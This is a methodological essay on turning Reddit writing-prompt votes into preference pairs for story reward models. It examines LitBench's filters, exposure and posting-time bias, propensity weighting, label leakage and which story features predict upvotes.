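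Fein and colleagues next filtered the stories by length. They removed stories of more than 2,048 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes), or roughly 1,500 English words. They also removed stories under 50 words, which they considered too short to represent creative fiction. These limits are much looser than StoryER's 200 to 800 words and allow the very short pieces that some prompts ask for.

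Once they had the eligible stories, they required a vote gap of at least 25%, measured against the winner's count. For a winner with $w$ votes and a loser with $l$, the condition is

$$\frac{w - l}{w} \geq 0.25$$

The winner must have at least a third more votes than the loser. A loser with 10 votes can only be paired with a story that has at least 14, which is why no chosen story in the test set has fewer.

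One weakness of the rule is that it applies the same percentage threshold to small and large vote counts. It accepts 14 against 10, a gap of 29%, but rejects 390 against 300, a gap of 23%, even though the second result is much stronger evidence of a preference. If 24 people each chose between two stories by tossing a coin, they would split 14 to 10 or more unevenly about 54% of the time. With 690 people, a split at least as uneven as 390 to 300 would happen less than once in a thousand tries. Real voters influence one another and can vote for both stories, so these odds are only a guide, but they suggest that some of the closest pairs LitBench keeps are not much better than guesses. A rule that required a wider percentage gap at low counts would work better.

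Fein and colleagues then applied the later-winner rule. In the remaining pairs, the chosen story was longer 65.25% of the time, so the final step was to balance length. They sorted the pairs by difference in length into a histogram with 100 bars and removed pairs until the two sides matched. For example, if the winner was 100 to 120 words longer in 650 pairs and shorter by the same amount in 350, they would need to delete 300 of the 650. Afterward, a model that always picks the longer story should be right about half the time, while the dataset still contains pairs with large differences in length.

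LitBench's finished training set has 43,827 pairs built from 50,309 stories, most of them posted between 2014 and 2022. The test set has 2,480 pairs built from 3,543 stories, which average 550 words. In both sets, a story appears in fewer than two pairs on average, compared with nearly four in StoryER.

### What the filters cost

To check their filtering, Fein and colleagues also built two larger training sets with fewer rules. One used only the ten-vote minimum and the vote gap, and contained about 395,000 pairs. The other dropped the minimum but kept the gap and the later-winner rule, and contained about 1.03 million. The set built with all the rules is around 11% the size of the first and 4% the size of the second. Despite the extra data, models trained on either larger set did worse on the LitBench test.

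These sizes also allow a rough estimate of how many pairs the later-winner rule removes. If the winner was the longer story in 65.25% of the training pairs, balancing would remove a little over 30% of them. The set would then have had around 63,000 pairs before balancing, or 16% of the 395,000. If posting time had nothing to do with votes, the later-winner rule should have left about half. The length limits explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it. The most likely explanation is that the earlier story usually has more votes, so the rule removes the large majority of pairs.

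### The thread under both recipes

The table shows what happens to each of the ten pairs from the invented thread, with the higher-scoring story listed first. It leaves out length balancing, which works across the whole dataset and could still remove any pair that LitBench keeps here.

| Pair | StoryER | LitBench |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | Out: B is above 0 | Out: A is earlier |
| A over C | Out: C is above 0 | Out: A is earlier |
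| A over D | Out: D is above 0 | Out: A is earlier |
| A over E | Kept | Out: E is below 10 |
| D over B | Out: B is above 0 | Kept |
| D over C | Out: C is above 0 | Kept |
| D over E | Kept | Out: E is below 10 |
| C over B | Out: C is below 50 | Kept |
| C over E | Out: C is below 50 | Out: E is below 10 |
| B over E | Out: B is below 50 | Out: E is below 10 |

The most popular story in the thread, A, is missing from LitBench. Under the later-winner rule, a story can win only against an earlier story with fewer votes and lose only to a later story with more. A was posted first and no later story got more votes, so it could not be in any pair. The rule would exclude any story that was both the first and the most popular in its thread, however large its lead. If r/WritingPrompts matches the rate that Max Woolf found across Reddit, this would happen in about one thread in six.

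A hit posted second does only slightly better, because it has just one earlier story to beat. The hits that appear in many pairs are those that were posted late and got more votes than many earlier stories, as D did. This doesn't make the remaining labels wrong, and D over C is better evidence of readers' taste than A over C. But LitBench's winners are an unusual selection of the forum's popular stories, and training data built from them may include rather few of the stories that most readers would remember.

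StoryER instead keeps A, even though some of A's lead over E may have come from timing. StoryER's pairs are the more natural choice for a model that has to filter out stories readers will dislike, provided that the zeros in those pairs reflect dislike. LitBench's pairs better match the task of choosing between two stories that have each found some readers.

### StoryReward: a small share of reader data

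The more recent *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports building about 100,000 preference pairs to train a reward model called StoryReward, although its table of statistics gives 93,729. Only about 6,000 of the pairs, or 6%, are based on reader engagement.

Those pairs come from Douban, a Chinese site where people review books and films and publish their own writing. The stories aren't written to shared prompts, so Xia and colleagues had to create a basis for comparing them afterward. They grouped stories that had the same genre label or came from the same author's column, and drew two from a group. Then they gave the titles and summaries to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and asked it for a single premise that could have led to both stories.

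This gives the reward model a prompt to read, but it doesn't control the comparison as a real shared prompt does. Neither writer was trying to fulfill the premise, and the two stories never competed for readers on the same page. One may have been online years longer or had an author with a much larger following. Xia and colleagues filtered out pairs with extremely low engagement, but they describe no correction for posting date or audience.

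They also give two versions of how they chose the winner. In their introduction, it is the story with more upvotes, but in their method section, it is the story with more readers. These can easily disagree. A story with 10,000 readers and 50 upvotes would beat one with 800 readers and 400 upvotes on readership, but lose to it on upvotes. Because a person counts as a reader even if they hated the story, readership is closer to a measure of exposure, which the other recipes try to keep out of the labels. They probably used readership, since the method section is the more detailed account.

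The other pairs involve machine-written text:

- In about 30,000, the chosen story is a human original and the rejected one is a rewrite by a language model, which had instructions to change something specific, such as the ending.
- In about 10,000, two language models wrote from the same premise, and the chosen text is by the one that could also see how the human author had continued.
- In most of the rest, language models wrote both stories and another language model picked the winner.

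Xia and colleagues checked the assumptions behind the first two kinds on only 20 samples each. They originally used the human continuation as the chosen text, but the resulting model performed poorly. They suspect it learned to recognize surface differences between human and machine prose instead of judging the stories. Pairs of human stories with real reader data avoid that shortcut. But when they replaced the 6,000 Douban pairs with as many machine-written ones, accuracy on their own test fell by only about one percentage point. StoryReward's performance is therefore evidence mainly for synthetic pairs and provides little evidence about the value of readers' clicks.

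## Correcting for posting time, position and audience

A story's vote count depends on both its appeal and its exposure. Ignoring downvotes, if $N$ people read a story and a share $q$ of them upvote it, it gets about $V = Nq$ votes. A reward model should learn $q$, but Reddit publishes only $V$.

Vote totals alone are not enough to determine which of two stories readers preferred. Suppose story A gets 100 votes from 1,000 readers and story B gets 20 votes from 100 readers. A has five times as many votes, but only 10% of its readers upvoted it, compared with 20% for B. If B's 20 votes had come from 200 readers, the two would tie at 10%, and if they had come from 1,000, A would be well ahead, at 10% to 2%.

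Dividing one story's votes by the other's shows how big a difference in readership it takes to make a label wrong:

$$\frac{V_A}{V_B} = \frac{N_A}{N_B} \times \frac{q_A}{q_B}$$

The story with more votes is also the better-liked one, measured by votes per reader, unless the ratio of readers between the two stories is greater than the ratio of votes. If story A has 100 votes and story B has 20, the label favoring A is wrong only if A had more than five times as many readers as B. But LitBench accepts pairs in which the winner has only a third more votes, and a third more readers would be enough to explain that difference.

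Differences in exposure can be far larger. In *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, Stoddard (2015) studied Reddit and Hacker News, a similar site for technology links. He looked at Hacker News articles that entered the main ranking within half an hour of submission with exactly three upvotes. Whether such an article started on the first page or a later one was partly luck, because it depended on the scores and ages of the other articles at that moment. Articles that started on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third. The gap is probably smaller under a writing prompt, since most threads have only a few stories and readers can scroll down.

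### The argument for the later-winner rule

The later-winner rule uses an inequality in place of the missing $N$. Readers who open the page after both stories are posted can read either one, while earlier readers could read only the first. The later story should therefore have no more readers than the earlier one. If it gets more votes, a larger share of its readers must have upvoted it. To apply the rule, a researcher needs only posting times, which Reddit publishes.

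The weak assumption is that people are equally likely to read a story wherever it appears on the page. Suppose 200 people read the first story before the second is posted. The second story then gets a few quick votes and moves to the top. Of the next 2,000 visitors, 1,600 read the second story and 800 read the first. The first story now has 1,000 readers and the second has 1,600. If one reader in ten upvotes each story, the scores will be 100 and 160. This pair passes both the later-winner rule and LitBench's minimum gap, although readers liked the two stories equally.

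Uneven traffic makes this more likely. A five-hour head start overnight might bring a handful of extra readers, while ten minutes during a surge could bring thousands. The rule treats both as the same kind of disadvantage for the later story. When the head start brings few extra readers, most of the votes come from people who saw both stories on the page, and the order of the stories during the surge can decide the result.

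A popular writer's followers may also go straight to that writer's new story and vote for it without looking at the others, and the rule can't detect this. Fein and colleagues list an author's existing reputation and the time of posting among the influences that may remain in LitBench's votes.

Herding also remains a problem, because once a later story takes the lead, voters see its higher score. The Stanford dataset's documentation says that the labels might differ from the result of a vote in which nobody saw the scores, and that models trained on the data may not generalize to settings where people vote independently.

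### A bias toward late stories

Search engine researchers had a similar problem with clicks. If someone skips the first result and clicks the third, they probably preferred the third. But if they click the first, they may never have looked at the others, so the click doesn't show a preference. The inferred preferences therefore always favor a lower result over a higher one. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, warn that algorithms trained on such preferences tend to reverse the displayed order unless researchers add further corrections.

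The later-winner rule is just as one-sided, since the chosen story is the later one in every pair. A reward model isn't given posting times, but it can learn to favor any feature of the text that correlates with late posting. Length is the obvious candidate, because long stories take longer to write. The length imbalance that Fein and colleagues had to remove may therefore come partly from this rule and partly from readers' taste for longer stories.

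Balancing length removes this clue but not others. For instance, someone who posts late can read the earlier replies and avoid the most obvious interpretation of the prompt. The model should learn to favor unusual interpretations if readers do, but the rule could teach it to favor them even if readers don't.

Researchers could use public data to test whether a story's text reveals when it was posted. *WritingPrompts Preferences*, the source of LitBench's training stories, includes posting times. A researcher could form pairs without looking at votes, balance them for length, and train a model to tell from the text which story was posted later. If the model did no better than chance, there would be little reason for concern. If it were right 60% of the time, some of a vote-trained model's accuracy could come from recognizing late stories.

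A less one-sided rule would keep pairs of stories posted within a few minutes of each other, whichever one won. Researchers could also keep pairs in which the earlier story won by more than any plausible difference in readership could explain. Both changes would bring back some of the forum's most popular stories, which the later-winner rule tends to exclude. However, pairs posted minutes apart may be scarce, and researchers would have to decide how large a difference in readership is plausible.

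### The evidence from LitBench

Fein and colleagues tested their filters by training a reward model on each of three versions of the data and comparing the models on the LitBench test set. All three were Bradley-Terry models built on the same small language model, a version of Meta's Llama with about one billion parameters.

| Training pairs | Ten-vote minimum | Later winner only | Length balanced | Accuracy levels off |
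|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 395,000 | Yes | No | No | Near 65% |
| About 1.03 million | No | Yes | No | Near 70% |
| 43,827 (LitBench) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Above both |

Fein and colleagues confusingly call the largest of these sets "unfiltered" even though they applied the later-winner rule to it. The figure caption more clearly distinguishes pairing by votes alone (the 65% result) from pairing by votes and timestamp (the 70% result). The 78% accuracy they report for their best model comes from a Llama with eight billion parameters, so the difference between 70% and 78% doesn't show how much balancing length helped.

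The difference between 65% and 70% suggests that posting time matters, but the two sets also differ in size and in whether stories needed ten votes. Size probably doesn't explain the gap, since accuracy had stopped rising in both cases. The larger set had no vote minimum, which should have made it noisier, so the timing rule may raise accuracy by more than five points on this test.

The model that reached 70% accuracy also strongly preferred the longer story. A model could do both on a length-balanced test by being right on 90% of the pairs where the longer story won and 50% of those where the shorter one won, which averages 70%. Such a model would be unreliable for a writer deciding whether to cut a scene.

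A more serious objection is that the test set went through the same filters as LitBench's training set. Without the timing rule, the earlier story probably wins most of the training pairs, so a model trained on them could learn to favor signs of early posting. That preference would hurt it on the test, where the later story wins every pair. Some of its low score may therefore come from the mismatch between training and test rather than from worse labels. Similarly, a model that learned to prefer long stories from unbalanced data can't benefit from that preference on a test balanced for length.

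The results show that the filters help a model predict filtered pairs. To find out whether they also help it predict what readers like, researchers would need a test that doesn't depend on the same filters. Joachims and colleagues did this in their search simulations. They trained on biased clicks but measured success against relevance ratings assigned by hand. For stories, new readers could read both stories in each pair in full, without seeing votes or posting order, and choose the one they prefer. Researchers could then score all three models against those choices.

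### Weighting votes by exposure

The later-winner rule discards most pairs, while inverse-propensity weighting keeps them and gives more weight to votes that were harder to get. *To Model or to Intervene* (2019), a comparison of ways to learn from clicks, defines the propensity of a search result as the probability that a user observes it. Results near the top have high propensities, so their clicks receive less weight.

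Joachims and colleagues start with a simple model in which a user first looks at a result and then decides whether to click. If $p_r$ is the chance of looking at the result in position $r$, then

$$P(\text{click}) = p_r \times P(\text{click if seen})$$

Dividing each click by $p_r$ cancels the effect of position on average. For stories, let $p$ be the chance that a visitor to the page reads a given story, and $q$ the chance that a reader votes for it. With $M$ visitors, the story gets about $M \times p \times q$ votes. Dividing by $p$ gives about $Mq$, the number it would have received if every visitor had read it. In the opening example, suppose 1,000 people visited the page and all of them read story A. If 100 of them read story B, its $p$ is 0.1 and its 20 votes count as 200, twice A's total. If 200 read B, its $p$ is 0.2 and its 20 votes count as 100, the same as A's total.

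To evaluate a ranking system $S$ from $n$ past searches, Joachims and colleagues use

$$\hat{R}(S) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \sum_{\text{clicked } y} \frac{\text{rank of } y \text{ under } S}{p_{\,\text{position where the user saw } y}}$$

A low value means that the system ranks the results people clicked near the top, after correcting for where those people saw them. The estimate is right on average only if every relevant result had some chance of being seen. Weighting can't correct for a story that nobody read, because there are no votes to weight.

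The weights also fit into the loss of a Bradley-Terry model. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023), a project on web search, trains with a loss that weights each document by the propensity of the top position divided by its own. With two stories and the votes for each, the same idea gives

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{V_A}{p_A} \ln P(\text{A preferred}) - \frac{V_B}{p_B} \ln P(\text{B preferred})$$

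If A has 100 votes at a propensity of 1 and B has 20 votes at 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 1/3. Without the weights, it would be lowest at 100/120, or 0.83. This version also keeps the size of the gap between A and B, which a simple chosen-or-rejected label discards.

Joachims and colleagues simulated clicks on search results that people had already rated. The chance that a simulated user looked at a result was inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth result was seen 10% of the time. About a third of all clicks were on irrelevant results. As the number of clicks grew, a learner that used the weights approached the performance of one trained directly on the human ratings, while a learner that ignored position barely improved. More data reduces random error but can't fix a bias that affects all of the data in the same way, so size alone is not a good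 reason to trust a story dataset.

Weighting can give a few votes enormous influence. At a propensity of 0.01, one vote counts as a hundred. With little data, the unweighted learner did better. The usual remedy is clipping, which raises any propensity below a chosen minimum to that minimum. With a minimum of 0.1, the same vote would count as only ten. Joachims and colleagues also found that the method is robust to propensities that are too high, but that setting small ones too low can do harm. Anyone weighting story votes by roughly guessed propensities should therefore keep the corrections modest.

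Using weights from another site wouldn't be safe. The web-search project's weights rose from 1 for the first result to 2.51 for the tenth. On the search engine for scientific articles where Joachims and colleagues tested their method, the propensity fell to about 0.12 by the 21st result, a weight of roughly 8. Attention may fall much faster on r/WritingPrompts, because readers may have to scroll past hundreds of words to reach the next story.

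Even with the right propensities, the simple model corrects only for whether people saw a story, not for herding.

### Estimating appeal from repeated snapshots

Stoddard estimated the effect of position without view counts by recording the positions and votes of articles on Hacker News and several large subreddits every ten minutes for two weeks in 2014. He defined an article's quality as the score it would get if every article were shown to the same number of users, with no visible scores or other social cues.

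His model treats the votes in each interval as a Poisson variable, a standard choice for counts. For article $i$ in position $j$, the expected number of votes is

$$\exp\left(a_i + b_j + \beta_{\text{age}} \times \text{age}_i + \beta_{\text{score}} \times \ln S_i\right)$$

Here $a_i$ is the article's own appeal, $b_j$ is the effect of its position, and $S_i$ is its current score. The other two terms account for interest in an article falling as it ages and for readers responding to its score.

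The model can separate appeal from position because articles move. Suppose an article gets 30 votes in ten minutes at position 10 and only 10 votes after it falls to position 40. If most other articles lose two-thirds of their votes after the same move, the model attributes the drop to position. An article that loses only half would get a higher estimate of appeal. For Reddit, Stoddard then calculated relative quality as

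$$Q_i = \frac{e^{a_i}(u_i - d_i)}{\max_k \; e^{a_k}(u_k - d_k)}$$

where $u$ and $d$ are an article's shares of upvotes and downvotes, and the best article in the subreddit gets a score of 1.

He couldn't check these estimates against a bias-free version of Reddit, so he used data from the music experiment by Salganik and colleagues. He fitted the model to the eight markets that ranked songs by downloads, then used it to predict downloads in a ninth, which listed songs in random order and hid the counts. The predictions were too low overall, but apart from that scaling error they closely matched the actual downloads.

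The results are encouraging for people who want to use votes. The rank correlation between estimated quality and final score ranged from 0.54 on r/worldnews to 0.80 on Hacker News. Articles of similar quality could end up with very different scores, but mediocre articles rarely became top hits and excellent ones rarely finished near the bottom. The correlations may be inflated, because the same votes went into both the quality estimate and the score, so a lucky run of votes could raise both.

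Stoddard also had to leave out articles that hardly anyone noticed. About 5,000 articles appeared on Hacker News during the study, and only 1,500 reached the main ranking. He concludes that popularity is a good guide to quality among articles that received a reasonable amount of attention. If the same is true of stories, this supports LitBench's ten-vote minimum, but not StoryER's practice of treating a score near zero as a sign of a bad story.

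Separating the effect of position from herding was harder. For r/news and r/pics, the full model implied that positions 200 to 300 got more views than the top 50, which makes little sense. High scores and high positions usually occur together, and the model's estimate of the visible score's effect apparently included some of the effect of position. Stoddard dropped the score term for those two forums.

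### What public data leave out

Neither method works on the existing story datasets. *WritingPrompts Preferences* doesn't include how many readers a story had, its position on the page or the history of its votes. Even the number of visits to each page wouldn't be enough because, as Stoddard points out, articles at the top may get many more views than those at the bottom, and an article with 5 votes could have had 5 viewers or 500.

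For new stories, a program could record the order and scores in each thread every few minutes and fit a model like Stoddard's. He warned that changes to Reddit's API had made it impractical to track upvote ratios for large numbers of articles. A project that followed a limited number of prompts and recorded only scores would need much less data, but it couldn't recover the history of the million stories already on the forum.

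Random display order would provide better evidence than any model of past votes. Joachims and colleagues spent a week swapping the top search result with one chosen at random from the first 21 positions. The same result got fewer clicks in lower positions, and the ratio between its click rates gave an estimate of the propensity at each position. A forum could also swap stories for some of its readers. If it shuffled the stories separately for every reader, they would all get about the same exposure once the last one was posted, and votes cast after that could be compared without weights. Earlier votes would still favor stories posted earlier.

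This would make the page less useful to readers, because good stories would sometimes appear below weak ones. Joachims and colleagues make the same point about search results. They used a small number of swaps to estimate propensities and left the results in their usual order while collecting clicks for training.

Two equally appealing stories can reach the same number of readers and still get different vote totals, because some groups of readers upvote more often than others. Suppose regulars on the forum upvote 20% of the stories they read, while visitors from Reddit's front page upvote only 5%. If the earlier story is read by 300 regulars and 700 visitors, it gets 95 votes. If the later one is read by 100 regulars and 900 visitors, it gets 65. Stoddard reduced this problem by discarding observations from the top few positions in each subreddit, since those articles might also have appeared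 on the front page. Applying that filter to stories could remove many of the votes on the most popular prompts. Researchers can't adjust for the mix of readers instead, because Reddit doesn't publish who cast each vote.

### Text added after the votes

Reddit users can edit their comments, so a dataset may contain text that wasn't there when people voted. A writer whose story does well might add "Edit: thank you for all the upvotes!" or a link to part two. A reward model could learn to treat such notes as signs of a good story, when they are a result of its success. This problem, in which the input reveals the label, is called label leakage.

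A small amount of leakage can noticeably inflate accuracy. Suppose 10% of the pairs in a test have a thank-you note only on the winning story, and a model gets all of them right. If it is right on 70% of the others, its overall accuracy will be 73%. The extra three points would disappear when the model judged new drafts, which have no such notes. The effect could be worse if developers used the judging model to train a language model, which could learn to end its stories by thanking readers for their votes.

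Fein and colleagues don't describe removing edits, thanks or links. The documentation for *WritingPrompts Preferences* doesn't mention any cleaning either, and the dataset has no field showing whether a writer edited a story. The Stanford dataset's creators left out edited posts but state no such rule for edited comments. They also removed the addresses behind links but kept the linked words, so a link labeled "part 2" would still leave "part 2" in the text.

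Authors' notes survive in at least one related dataset, *litbench ha with baseline*, a set of chosen and rejected stories on Hugging Face. One story opens with "part 1 of (I don't even know)" and "let me know if I should post the rest". It lost, with 40 votes to the winner's 91, perhaps because readers disliked that it was unfinished. The writer probably included the note from the start, so it isn't an example of leakage, but it shows that nobody had reduced the text to the story alone.

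Links to a writer's own subreddit or earlier work are harder to classify. A link that was there from the beginning doesn't reveal the result of the vote, but it can identify a writer who already has followers. A model that learned to reward those links would be predicting the size of a writer's audience.

To respect writers' copyright, Fein and colleagues released LitBench's test set as the Reddit identifiers of about 3,500 comments, along with code to download the texts. The code retrieves the stories as they are when someone runs it, including any later edits and excluding any stories their writers have deleted. Two teams that download the test set a year apart could therefore test their models on slightly different stories.

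Searching for phrases such as "thank you for the gold" would catch the most obvious notes that writers added after their stories did well. Researchers could then compare how often these phrases occur in chosen and rejected stories, remove them from the test set, and measure accuracy again. A broader check would give a reward model only the last 50 words of each story. If it were almost as accurate as with the full text, a person would need to read those endings to see whether the model was relying on good final lines or on writers' notes. The most reliable fix would be to use copies saved soon after each story was posted, before its writer knew how it had done.

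## What upvotes reward: length, humor, twists and fit to the prompt

Even if two stories had the same readers, one would usually get more votes than the other. To find out why, researchers have compared the texts of winning and losing stories. Length is the easiest difference to measure.

### Longer stories win more often

The longer story won about 65% of LitBench's pairs before Fein and colleagues balanced them. StoryER, by Chen and colleagues, shows a smaller difference. In its training set, high-voted stories averaged 491 words and low-voted ones 453, a gap of 8%. The gaps in the validation and test sets were 6% and 7%. StoryER's length limits kept these gaps small by preventing a two-paragraph story from being paired with a 1,500-word one.

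*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* compares r/WritingPrompts stories that scored at least 10 with those that scored less. The higher-scoring stories were 1.30 times as long on average. Some of that gap may come from moderators' removal notices, which the researchers found among the low-scoring "stories" and took out.

LitBench's rule that the winning story must have been posted later favors stories that took longer to write. The rule can't fully explain why winners tend to be longer, because the other two datasets didn't use it. If anything, their winners should have been shorter, since quick writers post first and have more time to collect votes.

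Voters could still be biased toward long stories. A long story fills more of the screen, so people scrolling may be more likely to stop at it. Some readers may also upvote a long story to thank the writer for the work. But the extra words may make the story better, for example by letting readers get to know a character before the ending depends on her. Both explanations are probably true of some stories.

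The effect of balancing, which deletes some of the pairs that longer stories won, depends on whether readers reward length for its own sake. If they do, balancing clearly helps, but it doesn't correct any labels, so pairs in which a padded story beat a better one can remain in the data.

If the longer stories won because their writers had developed them further, balancing the pairs by length discards good evidence. A model can still learn from the remaining pairs to rate more developed stories higher, but the shorter story now wins in half of the pairs instead of about a third. Short stories tend to depend on a single joke or twist, so a balanced dataset may overstate how much the forum's voters like them.

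View counts would help separate these explanations. *Predicting the Quality of Short Narratives from Social Media* (Wang, Chen and Li, 2017) used them for 28,320 stories from Quora, a question-and-answer site. Its models also used each story's word count, number of grammatical mistakes and counts of certain kinds of words, such as names of objects. With data like this, a researcher can check whether longer stories get more votes for the same number of views. To separate enjoyment from gratitude, a researcher would have to ask readers to compare a full story with a shortened version.

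### Twists, jokes and endings

Fein and colleagues annotated 50 LitBench pairs to see what the winners had in common. Many winning stories had an unexpected twist or surprising humor, including punchlines and wordplay. In one, a tyrant queen wins over her opponents with absurd politeness instead of war. Another, about a woman and her captor "Decimator", had humor that they judged to be between edgy and obscene.

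Many of the losing stories felt dry or unemotional. Others were hard to finish because the plot was confusing or the word choice was strange. One science-fiction story had a soldier with a chip, a woman named Gabby, a shape-shifting monster and several more characters, and its point of view kept changing.

Some losing stories had grammatical errors or were incoherent, but these flaws were not typical. This finding applies only to stories with at least 10 votes, since LitBench contains no others. Readers may well have passed over the least grammatical stories before those stories reached 10 votes.

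Fifty pairs are about a tenth of a percent of the dataset, and the researchers don't report how many winners or losers had a twist. They also don't say that they read the stories without knowing which had won, and it's easier to see a twist as clever when you know the story won.

One published example shows why the losing replies matter. The prompt asks for a story with a twist ending in 50 words or fewer. In the winning reply, a woman pulls back velvet curtains, sings to an echoing hall and bows to applause. Then she opens the microphone, pours out shampoo and washes her hair. In the losing reply, Satan defeats God after many long fights and smears his blood on the walls of a white room in an asylum. The two were presumably patients there.

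Both stories have a twist in the last sentence, so having a twist can't explain the result. The winner's twist is funnier and changes the meaning of earlier details, since the curtains, the echo and the applause all turn out to belong to a shower. The loser's twist changes who the characters are but gives readers less to reinterpret. The winning story switches between past and present tense, which apparently didn't lose it many votes.

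Chen and colleagues paid people to review 5,964 stories from r/WritingPrompts. For each story, a reviewer chose three to five of ten aspects, rated them and explained the ratings. About 62% of the reviews covered the ending and 44% covered the middle, a category that included twists. Only 13% covered humor, which suggests that jokes are less central to the forum than they appeared from the 50 pairs.

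The ratings for all ten aspects correlated with upvotes, and no aspect dominated. Chen and colleagues concluded that every aspect affects preference. But someone who enjoys a story may rate everything about it more highly, which would produce the same pattern even if the ending alone had won the votes. The opening didn't stand out either, so these ratings aren't evidence that people vote mainly on the first few paragraphs.

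### Finding patterns across the dataset

An automated analysis can cover many more pairs than a person can read. Fein and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes complicated data with a few features at a time. The analysis had five steps:

1. An embedding model from OpenAI turned each story into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers.
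2. The researchers subtracted the rejected story's numbers from the chosen story's, which left a description of how the two differed.
3. The autoencoder learned to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using an average of four per pair. This limit encourages each feature to represent one recognizable pattern.
4. A language model compared pairs in which a feature was strongly active with pairs in which it wasn't, and described the feature in words.
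5. A linear model gave each feature a weight and used the weighted total to predict which story had won.

The linear model picked the winner in 61.2% of held-out pairs. Fein and colleagues list ten features with their weights, which are positive for features associated with winning and negative for those associated with losing.

| Feature | Weight | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed inner thoughts and emotional self-reflection | 0.178 | 27.0% |
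| Storytelling about storytelling, such as breaking the fourth wall | 0.157 | 10.9% |
| Dialogue with wit, irony or dark humor | 0.139 | 12.1% |
| Warm family relationships | 0.107 | 26.4% |
| Reflection on the effects of strange events | 0.086 | 9.4% |
| First-person narration focused on the narrator's perspective | −0.288 | 27.4% |
| Long explanations of the story's world | −0.084 | 10.7% |
| Explanation through dialogue, with little narrative | −0.074 | 11.3% |
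| Sudden shift from despair to hope | −0.073 | 5.1% |
| Vivid pain, illness or death | −0.054 | 4.3% |

In their main text, Fein and colleagues list the strongest features as introspection, emotional resonance, storytelling about storytelling, and tonal shifts. The only tonal shift in the table is associated with losing, although the list could give the impression that readers reward all four features. The list also omits first-person narration, which has the largest weight.

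The negative weight on first-person narration is odd next to the positive weight on inner thoughts, because first-person narration suits inner thoughts. When features overlap, a linear model can give them opposite weights to correct for counting the same thing twice. So the table doesn't show that switching to the third person would bring more votes.

The descriptions are also less certain than the weights. In step 4, Fein and colleagues wrongly told the language model that the stories were written by language models, and they don't report testing its descriptions on new pairs.

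### Writing quality or community taste

In this analysis, literary features predict the votes, which is evidence that the votes follow patterns in the text. Fein and colleagues infer from this that LitBench's labels capture aspects of writing quality, a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports.

The 32 features explain only part of what a larger model can predict. The linear model's accuracy was about 61%, compared with 78% for the best model trained on LitBench and 50% for chance. Nobody has identified what accounts for the larger model's 17-point advantage. It could be subtler craft, or signs of late posting or of a popular author.

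The analysis also couldn't have detected most of the possible influences on votes other than quality, such as posting time, position on the page and the author's reputation, because its only input was the text.

The most serious problem is that a literary feature can also be something one community especially likes. Reddit's readers may enjoy jokes about storytelling more than other people do. Fein and colleagues treat humor inconsistently. They count the features in their table, including witty dialogue, as signs of writing quality, but their limitations section lists humor among the things other than a story's intrinsic merit that influence votes.

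Chen and colleagues found signs that their vote-trained model had learned tastes specific to r/WritingPrompts when they tried it on other kinds of writing. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gave the forum's high-voted stories an average of 0.69 and low-voted ones 0.35. A collection of books averaged 0.29 and short fairy tales 0.23. Chen and colleagues suspect that readers judge different styles of writing by different criteria. The comparison is rough because the books and fairy tales weren't replies to prompts, but a model that had learned only general writing quality should not have scored them below the low-voted stories.

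*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* offers better support for the quality interpretation. The researchers used algorithms to search for criteria that predict votes, then had a language model score stories on them. The strongest criteria for r/WritingPrompts were all ones a writing teacher would recognize: deliberate contrasts of image and tone, prose that reads aloud without stumbles, and small tensions that keep the reader going.

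Yet the stated criteria left out much of what predicts votes. The researchers measured the chance that a model ranks a random high-scoring story above a random low-scoring one, where guessing gives 0.5. A model that used 144 criteria reached 0.665, while one trained on the full text and the votes reached 0.79. Correcting for 70 features that seemed unrelated to quality lowered the full-text model's result to about 0.74, still clearly above that of the criteria model.

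The researchers had both models rank 7,236 machine-written stories to see what the criteria missed. The criteria model ranked stories higher for rising stakes, payoffs and dialogue, while the text-trained model ranked them higher for rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. This suggests that votes reward some qualities that are hard to put on a checklist, though the evidence is the models' rankings rather than new readers' judgments.

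The same project's results for r/Jokes make it less likely that people vote for stories mainly because of their punchlines. Stated criteria captured about 85% of the predictable part of the votes on jokes, but only 57% for stories. Misdirection was among the strongest criteria for jokes. If a good punchline were enough to win on r/WritingPrompts, the criteria should have worked about as well there.

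Wang and colleagues made a more modest claim for their Quora models. They wanted to predict how a large population would react to a story, not how literary critics would judge it. It is also safer to describe LitBench's labels as popular reactions than as critical judgments.

### Genre and popular prompts

Chen and colleagues say that fantastic stories, by which they probably mean fantasy, typically get more upvotes than others, but they give no figures. Comparing stories written for the same prompt removes most of any such advantage, although one story in a pair can still contain more fantasy than the other.

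The overall effect of the prompt is hard to estimate. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* reports that, among prompts with at least two stories in its dataset, knowing the prompt removes 48% of the uncertainty about whether a story scored 10 or more. But these prompts have only about 2.6 stories each, and small groups inflate this kind of estimate. If every prompt had two stories and a coin toss decided whether each story scored 10 or more, half of the prompts would have matching results by chance, so the prompt would seem to remove half of the uncertainty while having no effect. The researchers don't mention correcting for this, and much of the 48% could be an artifact.

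The researchers also tested whether the criteria work differently across genres by fitting separate criteria models to different kinds of stories. This did not narrow the gap with the text-trained model (0.126, compared with 0.124 for a single criteria model). The votes that the criteria can't explain are therefore probably not just a result of mixing readers with different tastes, such as horror and comedy fans, at least for the groups the researchers could identify.

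*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) uses a prompt's popularity as a sign of its quality, and the paper states that this is an assumption. It kept r/WritingPrompts prompts with a score above 5, more than two comments and at least one comment that scored above 2. This may be a sensible way to remove dull prompts, but it isn't evidence that popular prompts lead to better stories.

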